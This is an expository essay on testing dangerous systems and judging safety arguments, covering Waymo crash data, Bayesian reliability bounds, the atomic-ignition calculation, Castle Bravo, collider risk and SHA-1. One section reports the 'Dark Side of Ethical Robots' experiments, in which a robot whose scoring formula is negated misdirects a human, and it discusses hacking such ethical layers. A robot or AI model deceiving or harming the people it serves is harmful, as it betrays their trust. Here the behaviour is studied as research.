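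Waymo reports a rate of crashes causing serious injury or worse that is 95 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. It reports an 82 per cent lower rate for crashes causing any injury. Differences this large take far fewer miles to establish than the 20 per cent improvement in the table, because chance is much less likely to produce them.

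The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion from older data in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in four cities and found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. The researchers could not make this comparison for other companies because they don't have to disclose how far their cars drive.

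That comparison depends partly on judgement. Driverless-car companies must report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the crash reports and decided which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They kept 22 per cent of the 736 reports. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that average human drivers include distracted people in old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are now, which is a reasonable comparison but not the only one.

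There is strong evidence, then, that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver on injuries in the places where they operate, but it doesn't extend to every setting. Waymo notes, for example, that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

The company uses a *safety case* to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After the release, the company uses the crash data to check that argument.

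### Starting from the design

Testers usually know something about a machine before they run it. If someone has examined the design and is fairly sure that it rules out the failure, fewer runs should be needed. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine an earlier belief with new evidence, but it usually requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. *Conservative* Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that the analyst can defend, and uses the worst case for everything else.

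Suppose an analyst has correctly derived from three premises that a robot will never fail in a certain way, and is at least 85 per cent sure, as in the earlier calculation, that all three premises hold. The analyst only needs to support the weaker claim that the robot fails in this way no more than once in 1,000 runs.

The analyst does not know how to divide the remaining 15 per cent among the possible failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini noted in their 1993 paper that a system whose proof contains an error could fail very often or hardly ever. Tests would quickly expose a robot that failed on every second run. The worst case for the claim is a robot that fails slightly more often than once in 1,000 runs, because the claim is then false and tests are least likely to reveal it. So the analyst assigns the whole 15 per cent to that failure rate.

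Imagine 1,000 robots, each with equally good analysis behind it. In the worst case, 850 of them never fail and the other 150 fail just over once in 1,000 runs. Now each robot does 1,210 runs. All 850 sound robots get through without a failure. Each faulty one has a chance of 0.999¹²¹⁰, or about 0.30, of doing the same, so about 45 of them also get through. The proportion of sound robots among those with perfect records is

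850 ÷ (850 + 45) ≈ 0.95.

After 1,210 runs without a failure, the analyst can be 95 per cent sure of the claim. Testing alone would take about 3,000 runs to give 95 per cent confidence in it, and confidence is a weaker thing to have than a probability. In general, if θ is the initial probability that the failure is impossible and *b* is the failure rate in the claim, the probability after *n* successes is at least

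θ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

The result can depend heavily on the starting figure, and the analysis may not justify 85 per cent. If it justified only 50 per cent, then 500 sound robots and about 149 faulty ones would pass the same 1,210 runs. The probability that a robot that passed was sound would then be 77 per cent instead of 95, even though the test results would be identical. An analyst who started at 95 per cent would need no tests to reach that figure.

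Littlewood and Strigini doubted that people could usually justify high confidence in a system before testing it. Software engineers had often made very strong claims for their methods with little evidence. Even if a method has produced an adequate system in all of its *n* uses so far, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at only (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. This estimate also assumes that the next project resembles the previous ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no satisfactory way to measure that.

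In 2011 they argued that good design and verification practice is best treated as evidence for a "probability of perfection", which θ represents here. But they complained that nobody was collecting the data needed to estimate it, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The objection is therefore strong against any particular figure. It is weaker against the method, because the analyst has to state the figure, and a sceptic can then substitute a lower one and see how many more runs are needed.

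The tests must also be able to expose the mistakes the analyst is worried about. If the analysis assumed a level floor and a fresh battery, and the testers use the same conditions, then 1,210 successes are no evidence that those conditions will hold elsewhere.

### Finding influences that nobody listed

Testing is better than analysis at finding influences that nobody has thought of. People discovered the radio signals in Layzell's circuits, for example, only because they ran the circuits and looked at the output.

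Experiments have exposed a hidden influence in ordinary software too. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, so that if one version fails, the others can outvote it. Suppose each version fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two given versions would both fail on only one input in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report that when researchers tried this approach, reliability improved, but by much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so even teams that never speak to each other tend to write programs that fail on the same inputs.

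Varying the test conditions can do more to reveal unknown influences than adding runs. Suppose something in one out of every 20 buildings makes the robot fail, and nobody knows what it is. A team that does 3,000 runs in a single randomly chosen building has a 5 per cent chance of discovering the problem. If it does one run in each of 59 randomly chosen buildings, the chance is about 95 per cent, because the chance of missing the problem is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. Once the robot has failed, the team can look for the cause and add it to the specification so that an analyst can take it into account.

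## When is a test too dangerous to run?

Every run that might expose a hidden fault in a robot could also injure somebody. Whether the run is worth the danger depends on what people would do differently after seeing the result. If a warehouse will fence off a pit however well its robot performs, asking volunteers to walk past the pit to see whether the robot saves them would put them at risk without changing the warehouse's decision.

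Decision theorists call the benefit of a test its *value of information*: how much better people can expect their decision to turn out if they see the result first. A test is worth running when

*V* > *C* + *H*

where *V* is the value of information, *C* is the cost of the test in money and time, and *H* is the expected harm of running it. To find *H*, multiply the probability of each possible harm by how bad it would be, then add up the results.

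### Three ways to study the hole robot

Suppose the warehouse managers can either fence the pit or rely on a robot like robot A to stop people before they reach it. The numbers here are invented. The fence counts as a loss of 100 points and a fall as a loss of 1,000. The managers think there is an 80 per cent chance that the robot is reliable, in which case nobody will fall. If it is unreliable, they expect one fall over its working life.

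Without further study, relying on the robot has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 points, so the managers should build the fence and lose only 100. If they knew for certain whether the robot was reliable, they would need the fence only 20 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 20. Certainty would therefore save them 80 points, so no study can be worth more than that.

Real studies are less than perfect. Suppose that each kind always passes a reliable robot but catches only a fraction *q* of unreliable ones, and that the managers rely on a robot that passes and build the fence if it fails. Their expected cost is then

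0.2(1 − *q*) × 1,000 + 0.2*q* × 100

and *V* is the amount by which this falls short of 100.

| Way of studying the robot | Unreliable robots caught | *V* | *C* | *H* | *V* − *C* − *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis alone | 60% | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Surrogate test | 90% | 62 | 15 | 0 | 47 |
| Real person near the real pit | 100% | 80 | 20 | 100 | −40 |

The harm in the last row is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 100, assuming that an unreliable robot has an even chance of letting a volunteer fall during the trials. This test is the most informative of the three, but it isn't worth running. Making it cheaper wouldn't help, because the harm alone exceeds the 80 points that certainty is worth.

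Analysis only just justifies its cost. If it caught half of the unreliable robots instead of 60 per cent, a robot that passed would still have an 11 per cent chance of being unreliable. The managers would still build the fence, so the analysis would not change their decision.

The managers could also run the surrogate test first and bring in a volunteer only if the robot passed. The chance that the robot is unreliable would then be about 2.4 per cent, and the expected harm to the volunteer would drop from 100 points to 12. But the managers would also learn less from the second test. Its value would be 22 points, so with 12 points of expected harm, it would be worth running only if it cost less than about 10.

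If a fence cost 200 points instead of 100, the test with a real person would pass the rule, since it would be worth 160 points against a cost and harm of 120. The surrogate test would still be the better choice, worth 144 points against a cost of 15. But a rule that lets somebody else's saving on a fence outweigh a volunteer's injury is clearly incomplete, which is one reason people have written separate ethical codes for experiments on human beings.

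A sceptic might also ask where the 80 per cent came from. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this objection when it compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. It replies that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options they must choose between.

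### What a stand-in leaves unproved

The hole experiments by Winfield and colleagues were surrogate tests, in which a harmless stand-in replaces the dangerous part. The hole was a square in software, so nothing could fall into it, and small robots replaced people. The robots could not detect the hole, much like people who haven't noticed it.

The result of a test on a stand-in applies to the real situation only if the stand-in matches the real thing in every respect that affects the result. Repeating the test with the same stand-in can't confirm that it matches. Someone has to examine how the result came about and which parts of the set-up it depended on.

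Robot A's dithering between two proxies would probably carry over to a real pit, because the decision cycle that caused it would be the same there. The successful rescues are less likely to carry over, because they relied on the proxy's own obstacle avoidance. A person might not notice a robot seven centimetres across, or might trip over it and fall into the pit.

The timing is worse still. The consequence engine looks 10 seconds ahead, and a proxy covers 0.7 metres in that time. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres a second covers that in half a second, the length of one decision cycle. If the engine looked no further ahead than it did in the experiments, robot A would barely have started to move when the person reached the edge.

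The experiments also don't show whether any sensor could find a real pit. They don't show how much harm a collision or a fall would cause either, because Winfield and colleagues chose the danger scores themselves.

Experimenters can close some of these gaps one at a time. They could dig a real pit and fill it with foam to test the sensors, or push a dummy towards it at walking speed to test the timing. They could ask volunteers to walk across a solid floor while the robot cuts in front of them, to see how people react. Each test safely reproduces one part of the situation, but the combination remains untested, so that part of the case for the robot has to come from analysis.

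### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Some dangerous tests have no reliable substitute. Physicists working on the first atomic bombs asked whether an explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. The reaction they feared would begin only above a certain temperature, so a smaller explosion couldn't settle the question and they had to calculate the answer.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the first bomb test. If an explosion made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would collide and fuse, releasing energy that could heat the air around them. The reaction would spread only if it produced energy faster than the hot air lost it. The hot air loses energy mainly through radiation, which fast electrons give off as they pass nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes.

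The physicists defined a safety factor,

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

and looked for any temperature at which it fell below 1. Where they were unsure of a quantity, their policy was to exaggerate the danger. For example, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they made assumptions that almost certainly put the rate too high.

On those assumptions the losses always exceeded the gains, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Around 10 million electronvolts, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees Celsius, the losses were less than three times the gains. That would be a small safety margin if a bomb could heat the air that much. According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching such temperatures would take bombs of more than 1,000 cubic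 metres, far larger than any then under consideration. Even then, the electrons in such a large hot region would lose additional energy to the light passing through it, which would add to the margin.

A rough calculation shows why the bomb would have to be so big. To keep the reaction going, it would have to heat a ball of air nearly 60 metres in radius, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At that temperature each nucleus carries about 15 million electronvolts, and a kilogram of fissile material releases about 5 × 10²⁶ million electronvolts when all of it splits. So

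(4 × 10³¹ × 15) ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) ≈ 1.2 million kilograms.

That is 1,200 tonnes, before counting the energy that the electrons would take up or the large share that would never heat the air.

The argument therefore didn't depend on the safety factor alone. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" still called further work highly desirable, because the reasoning was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. Teller had written in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. To ignite, the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

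### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory that produced the 1946 report, later got a different calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new kind of hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers expected only the lithium-6 to supply tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically. But most of the fuel was lithium-7, and The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* explains that neutrons from the explosion turned it into tritium too. Like Layzell with his copper tracks, the designers knew the lithium-7 was there but missed something it could do.

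The planners of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, however, had allowed for an error in the predicted yield. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the scientists running the test asked the designers for the highest yield they thought possible. The designers' answer, sent eleven days before the explosion, allowed for 15 megatons. The test organisers based protection for people on the maximum yield and protection for equipment on the most probable yield. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had used an even higher figure to set the distances for aircraft, which may have saved lives.

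This didn't protect the people on nearby atolls. Fallout reached them within hours and overexposed about 665 residents to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the extra yield from the lithium made the contamination worse, but that fallout would still have contaminated the atolls if Bravo had exploded as predicted. A later shot in the same series yielded 7 megatons and produced a cloud of about the same height and width as Bravo's.

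How the organisers chose to test the bomb mattered more. Dropping bombs from aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, but no crew could have dropped one accurately enough for the instruments to take detailed measurements. Taking off near Honolulu with an experimental bomb was also dangerous. The organisers put Bravo on a reef instead, where the explosion threw up coral debris that soon fell back to the surface. This choice increased *V*, but it also increased *H*, mostly for people who had no part in the decision.

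The organisers cancelled two later shots when there was too little left to learn. Bravo's success had made one bomb design obsolete. The device was already assembled on the site and might have had the highest yield of any American test, but the scientific director, Alvin Graves, decided there wasn't enough reason to explode it, even though taking it apart and shipping it home would cost more money. His choice fits the decision rule, since money already spent is no reason to run a test. The organisers cancelled the other shot after a related device performed badly, because they could already tell that this one wouldn't work as intended.

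### When the argument itself may be wrong

The atmospheric calculation, which concerned a danger to everyone, was right, but the Bravo prediction was wrong by a factor of two. Before either explosion, an outsider would have had trouble telling which to trust. The problem is acute when an analysis gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, because *H* then depends on a number that comes entirely from that analysis.

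Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula for this. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*).

Of these quantities, a safety report provides only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The decision should depend on P(*X*), the overall probability of catastrophe, which also accounts for the chance that the argument contains a mistake.

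Take a report that puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Among a billion reports of this quality, each about a different danger, a million would contain a flaw, and a catastrophe would follow in about 1,000 of those cases. The sound reports would add only one more. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would make almost no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from the flawed reports.

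The same formula applies to an inability claim, for which P(*X*|*A*) is zero, so the whole risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. For an ordinary robot this risk is seldom alarming, and test runs can reduce the doubt. Ord and colleagues point out that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is worth much further study, though the same chance of a house fire isn't.

To estimate how often careful arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with biomedical journals, which formally retract about 6 papers in 100,000. One statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though such mistakes can kill. These figures come from fields far from physics, and many mistakes don't overturn a paper's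 conclusion. Still, they make it hard to believe that any single argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws in the theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. They count Bravo as a failure of the model, because its designers understood the nuclear physics but their model of this explosion was too narrow. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, since nobody then knew that radioactive decay was heating it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

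When the reported risk is one in a billion, a flaw in the analysis could mean that the danger is much greater than reported, but it can't be much smaller because the figure is already close to zero. The objection to the formula that a flaw might just as easily mean a smaller danger therefore holds for moderate risks but not for tiny ones.

A more worrying objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, since there is no plausible mechanism either way, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses a related objection, Pascal's mugging, in which someone can block any action by claiming it has a small chance of causing an enormous disaster. It replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from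 tiny, but this doesn't answer the objection for risks whose probabilities are tiny.

Readers can also turn the formula on the paper that proposes it. Ord and colleagues accept this and suppose that there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in the example would then be

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still about a hundred times what the report claimed.

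The most serious difficulty is estimating P(*X*|not *A*), the number people need to argue about, because there is seldom any data for it. A flaw in an argument for safety removes one reason for ruling disaster out, but others may remain, so the flaw alone doesn't make disaster likely. In the example, if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about two in a billion, close to the figure in the original report.

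### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders are a good test of the formula because physicists reviewed their safety in detail. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva might destroy the Earth. They worried that a collision could create a black hole, produce a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself, or make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light.

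The main argument that colliders are safe relies on cosmic rays, fast particles that have been striking the Moon, the Earth and the stars for billions of years. Many have more energy than any collider can give a particle. These collisions are in effect a natural surrogate test, and they seem to be harmless, since the Moon and stars are still there.

Cosmic rays hitting the Moon are an imperfect substitute for collisions in a collider. Whatever a cosmic ray creates there keeps moving fast and might pass through the Moon without reacting, while two beams that meet head-on can leave something almost at rest, with much more time to do damage. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) therefore used collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any dangerous clumps from these would slow down and eventually end up inside newly forming stars. If the clumps destroyed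 stars, astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The estimated risk was less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. Even if each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the reported risk.

There was a flaw in how the evidence was used. Anyone who asks whether their planet has survived must be living on one that has, even in a universe where such collisions often destroy planets. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it using a model of when planets form, and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

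Ord and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence that experts can miss important flaws. But the corrected figure was lower than the one it replaced, so the case also shows that a conclusion can still hold after someone finds a flaw in the argument for it. A single case can't establish how dangerous flawed arguments usually are.

In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several reasons to think that black holes made by the LHC would not endanger the Earth. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar charged black holes, which would have stopped inside the Earth and other bodies long ago without destroying them. If black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron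 stars. Astronomers observe that these very dense stars have lasted far longer than that would allow.

Separate arguments reduce P(not *A*) because all of them have to be wrong. Suppose each of three arguments has a 1-in-100 chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. But if there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake common to all three, such as a false assumption about gravity, the chance that all three are wrong is about 1 in 10,000. Adding a fourth argument with the same assumption would barely reduce that chance.

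Ord and colleagues praised the analysis but didn't think it should be the last word. They supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, with a world population of 6.5 billion. The part of the risk due to flawed arguments would then have to satisfy

P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*) ≤ 1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

"Probing the Improbable" argues that if the chance of a serious flaw in the LHC safety argument was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent for the risk to be acceptable. The paper considers it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument. That seems too pessimistic about the LHC, since most mistakes in a long calculation about black holes would not make the world any less safe. But the paper is right that the safety report hadn't justified such a low figure, and that it needed expertise from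 outside physics.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the LHC. If the physics is right, that figure may well follow. But the total risk is that low only if people are wrong about such things less than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. The LHC has since run for years without harm, although by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning nobody could have survived to observe a disaster.

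### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to rule out harm in advance could itself be dangerous. He made this case in a letter of April 1979, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people learn mainly by making mistakes and correcting them, so requiring a guarantee that something will work before anyone may try it would prevent people from trying anything new. He wrote that the steam engine would never have met such a standard.

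He argues that early versions of a machine are rarely reliable and that later ones improve because people find the faults, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. He also argues that proving no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because the analyst has to rule out an endless list of imagined dangers. In his view, a society that spends heavily on preventing particular accidents has less money and effort left for dealing with the ones it failed to imagine.

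Wildavsky called the two approaches *anticipation*, preventing harm beforehand, and *resilience*, the capacity to recover after something unexpected. He wanted a balance that leaned towards resilience. In energy policy, this meant keeping a variety of sources so that the failure of any one would be bearable. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

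He also objected to adding caution on top of a risk assessment. If analysts have already weighed each outcome by how likely and how bad it is, he argued, then being "conservative" as well counts the same risk twice. This is a good objection to padding *H* in the decision rule, but not to the formula of Ord and colleagues, which corrects a probability that leaves out the chance of error.

Opponents replied that trial and error works only when people can notice a mistake quickly and correct it without unbearable losses. If the first atomic bomb test had ignited the atmosphere in 1945, nobody would have been left to correct the mistake. Resilience depends on survivors with resources, so it can't protect against a harm that would destroy both.

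This objection seems decisive for the few dangers it applies to. According to the publisher's summary of his later book on the subject, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but maintained that resilience is usually the better strategy. Even in 1979, he favored guarding against the most likely and most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they arose.

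Most irreversible harms fall in between. If a volunteer dies in a pit, the engineers can still correct the robot. The Bravo organisers also learned from the explosion, but the islanders suffered the harm. Trial and error was possible in both cases because somebody could learn from the mistake. Whether it was acceptable depends largely on who was harmed and whether they had agreed to the risk, and Wildavsky's argument about society as a whole doesn't settle that.

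Sometimes people can learn from smaller mistakes instead. Ord and colleagues note that if a risk estimate also predicts how often minor accidents should happen, anyone can compare that prediction with the record. The warehouse managers could count near misses at a rope set well back from the pit. If their estimate implied two a month and the staff counted twenty, the managers would learn before anybody reached the edge that their estimate of falls was probably too low as well.

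## When must a harm be shown, and when is analysis accepted instead?

People sometimes run an experiment to show a harm they could have worked out on paper. Vanderelst and Winfield did this with a robot that helps people. They published the robot's scoring formula, so a reader can predict most of the results and then see what the experiment added.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, imagined a robot called Walter helping its owner in a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and the player guesses which. Walter can see the ball with X-ray vision. In the laboratory version, two NAO humanoid robots played the assistant and the human. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong, and a robot pressed a button by walking onto it. The experimenters told the assistant which button was correct. The robot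 playing the human headed for one of the buttons without this information.

About once a second, the assistant chose among five actions: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. A separate part of its program, the Ethical Layer, predicted where each action would leave both robots and scored the results. It inferred the human's goal from the direction she was moving. It assumed that she would go wherever the assistant pointed, and that the robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.

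### Deriving the aggressive robot

The score depends on the predicted final distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

*q* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−10 × (*d* − 0.25)))

where exp(*x*) means *e* raised to the power *x*. At the wrong button *d* is 0, so *q* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2.5)) ≈ 0.08. Half a metre away it is 0.92. Suppose the buttons are 1.5 metres apart. Then *q* is almost exactly 1 at the correct button.

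The ethical version of the robot uses only the human's score and picks the action that makes it highest. The table gives that score for each action, on the assumption that the robot reaches a button first if it walks there, so a human heading for the same button stops half a metre short.

| Assistant's action | Human heading for wrong button | Human heading for correct button |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 1.00 |
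| Point at correct button | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Point at wrong button | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Walk to correct button | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Walk to wrong button | 0.92 | 1.00 |

If the human is heading for the wrong button, the ethical robot should point at the correct one.

To make the robot aggressive, Vanderelst and Winfield put a minus sign in front of the human's score, so the action that is worst for her now scores highest. If she is heading for the correct button, pointing at the wrong one scores −0.08 and everything else scores about −1, so the robot should misdirect her. If she is already heading for the wrong button, doing nothing, walking to the correct button and pointing at the wrong one all tie at −0.08. She loses in all three cases, but the formula doesn't determine which action the robot will choose.

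The robot enforces the best action only if the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 0.2. They differ by 0.92 in both columns, so this rule doesn't require the robot to stay still. The published method includes no rule for breaking ties.

A third version, the competitive robot, is scored on its own distance from the wrong button instead of the human's. Walking to the correct button scores 1.00 and standing halfway between the two scores 0.993, so the robot should go to the correct button. The difference is less than 0.01 because the formula measures distance from the wrong button, not whether anybody has reached the correct one.

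### What the trials added

The robots behaved as the formula predicts. When a human was heading for the correct button, the aggressive robot pointed her towards the wrong one, and she changed direction. The competitive robot went to the correct button whatever she did, and blocked her if she was heading there too. Where the formula gave a tie, the ethical and aggressive robots both did nothing.

A reader can even use the formula to correct a report of the trials. Winfield's summary, Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), appears to describe the competitive robot walking to the incorrect button when the human chooses that button. The formula would give that button a score of 0.08, so this must be a slip, and the traces in the paper confirm that the robot went to the correct button.

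*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), a revised version of the paper, calls the ease of the change "hardly surprising", since helping and harming need the same ability to predict what someone will do. If so, the trials need a justification other than the discovery that the change was easy.

The trials did test some of the assumptions behind the derivation. The assistant had to recognise the human's goal from a few steps of walking and point before she arrived. Either could have failed, as the walking-time estimates did in the later NAO trials by Bremner and colleagues. But the trials could not test the assumption that matters most for real people, that the human follows the robot's advice, because the experimenters had programmed the second NAO to follow it. A person who had lost twice by following Walter's advice would probably stop listening to it.

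The trials may have been more useful for persuading people. In 2014, a BBC interviewer asked Winfield whether someone who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. He wrote in 2016 that the answer was obviously yes, but that he hadn't realised at the time of the interview how easy it would be. He still thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks. By 2018, when Robohub published *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into driverless cars.

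Both versions of the paper report the same experiments, so the trials alone can't explain why he changed his mind. The later version adds an argument about who might change the line of code. A manufacturer could do it to exploit customers, a user or engineer could choose bad settings, or a hacker could alter a whole fleet of cars. Vanderelst and Winfield considered hacking the most serious of these. They claimed that explicitly ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" to it because a few rules control so much of what the robots do.

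The trials don't test that claim, because they include no robot without an Ethical Layer for comparison. Someone could also make an ordinary driverless car dangerous by reversing a line of its steering code. The argument is more convincing for harms like misdirection, which require predicting what the victim will do. The ethical robot already has the code for that prediction, which an attacker would otherwise have to write.

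The weakness comes from a useful feature, the separation of the Ethical Layer from the rest of the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, kept the layer separate partly so that people could verify it independently and swap in different ethics for different uses. But putting the rules in one place also makes them easier to corrupt. Winfield later described those few lines as "a single point of vulnerability" in his contribution to Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*.

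Publishing this harmful method probably helped attackers very little, because the method is just a minus sign, and anyone able to load altered code onto the robot could think of it. Nobody lost money in the trials either. Under the decision rule for dangerous tests, an experiment with almost no expected harm is worth running even if it teaches only a little.

The discussion of remedies was at least as useful as the trials, but it also needed checking. In the 2016 version, a robot would contact a secure server to authenticate its ethical rules, and a failure would disable the robot. In the 2018 version, a failure would disable only the rules, and the robot would keep running without them. An attacker could then turn off the protection just by blocking the connection. That may be acceptable for a toy, but not for a machine that relies on those rules to keep people safe.

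### A break on paper and a break in practice

In computer security, twelve years passed between an analysis of a weakness in SHA-1 and a demonstration of it. SHA-1 is a *hash function*, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number, here 160 binary digits long. People use the number as a fingerprint of the file. A digital signature, for example, usually covers the fingerprint rather than the whole document. If someone can make two files with the same fingerprint (a *collision*), a signature on one is also valid for the other.

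Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints. The security of SHA-1 depended on how hard they were to find. Finding one by trying files at random would take about 2⁸⁰ calculations. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed only about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,000 times fewer. They had not produced a collision, and the calculation was barely affordable for anyone. In *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1*, the security expert Bruce Schneier estimated that a machine costing $25 million to $38 million could find one in 56 hours.

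Schneier quoted Jon Callas of the encryption company PGP, who said it was "time to walk, but not run, to the fire exits." Schneier told ordinary users not to panic, but he expected the attack to improve and said it was time to move to another hash function.

A reader of Schneier's blog objected that a forger would find only gibberish with the right fingerprint, not a convincing contract. Schneier replied that an attacker could write one message ordering the purchase of 1,000 shares and another ordering their sale, then add different numbers of invisible characters to each until a pair had the same fingerprint. When the reader suggested checking for those characters, Schneier asked who could think of every other attack and test for it. He also passed on a comment from the cryptographer Niels Ferguson, who said it was impractical to analyse whether a collision would matter in every place he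 used a hash function, and that replacing the function was easier and safer.

The American standards agency, NIST, acted on the analysis. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to use the stronger SHA-2 instead after 2010. That deadline slipped, and NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for signatures at the end of 2013, according to its *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (2017). Google's Chrome team announced in 2014 that it would phase out SHA-1 gradually. All these decisions came before anybody had produced a collision, but many companies kept using SHA-1, partly because a real attack still seemed impractical.

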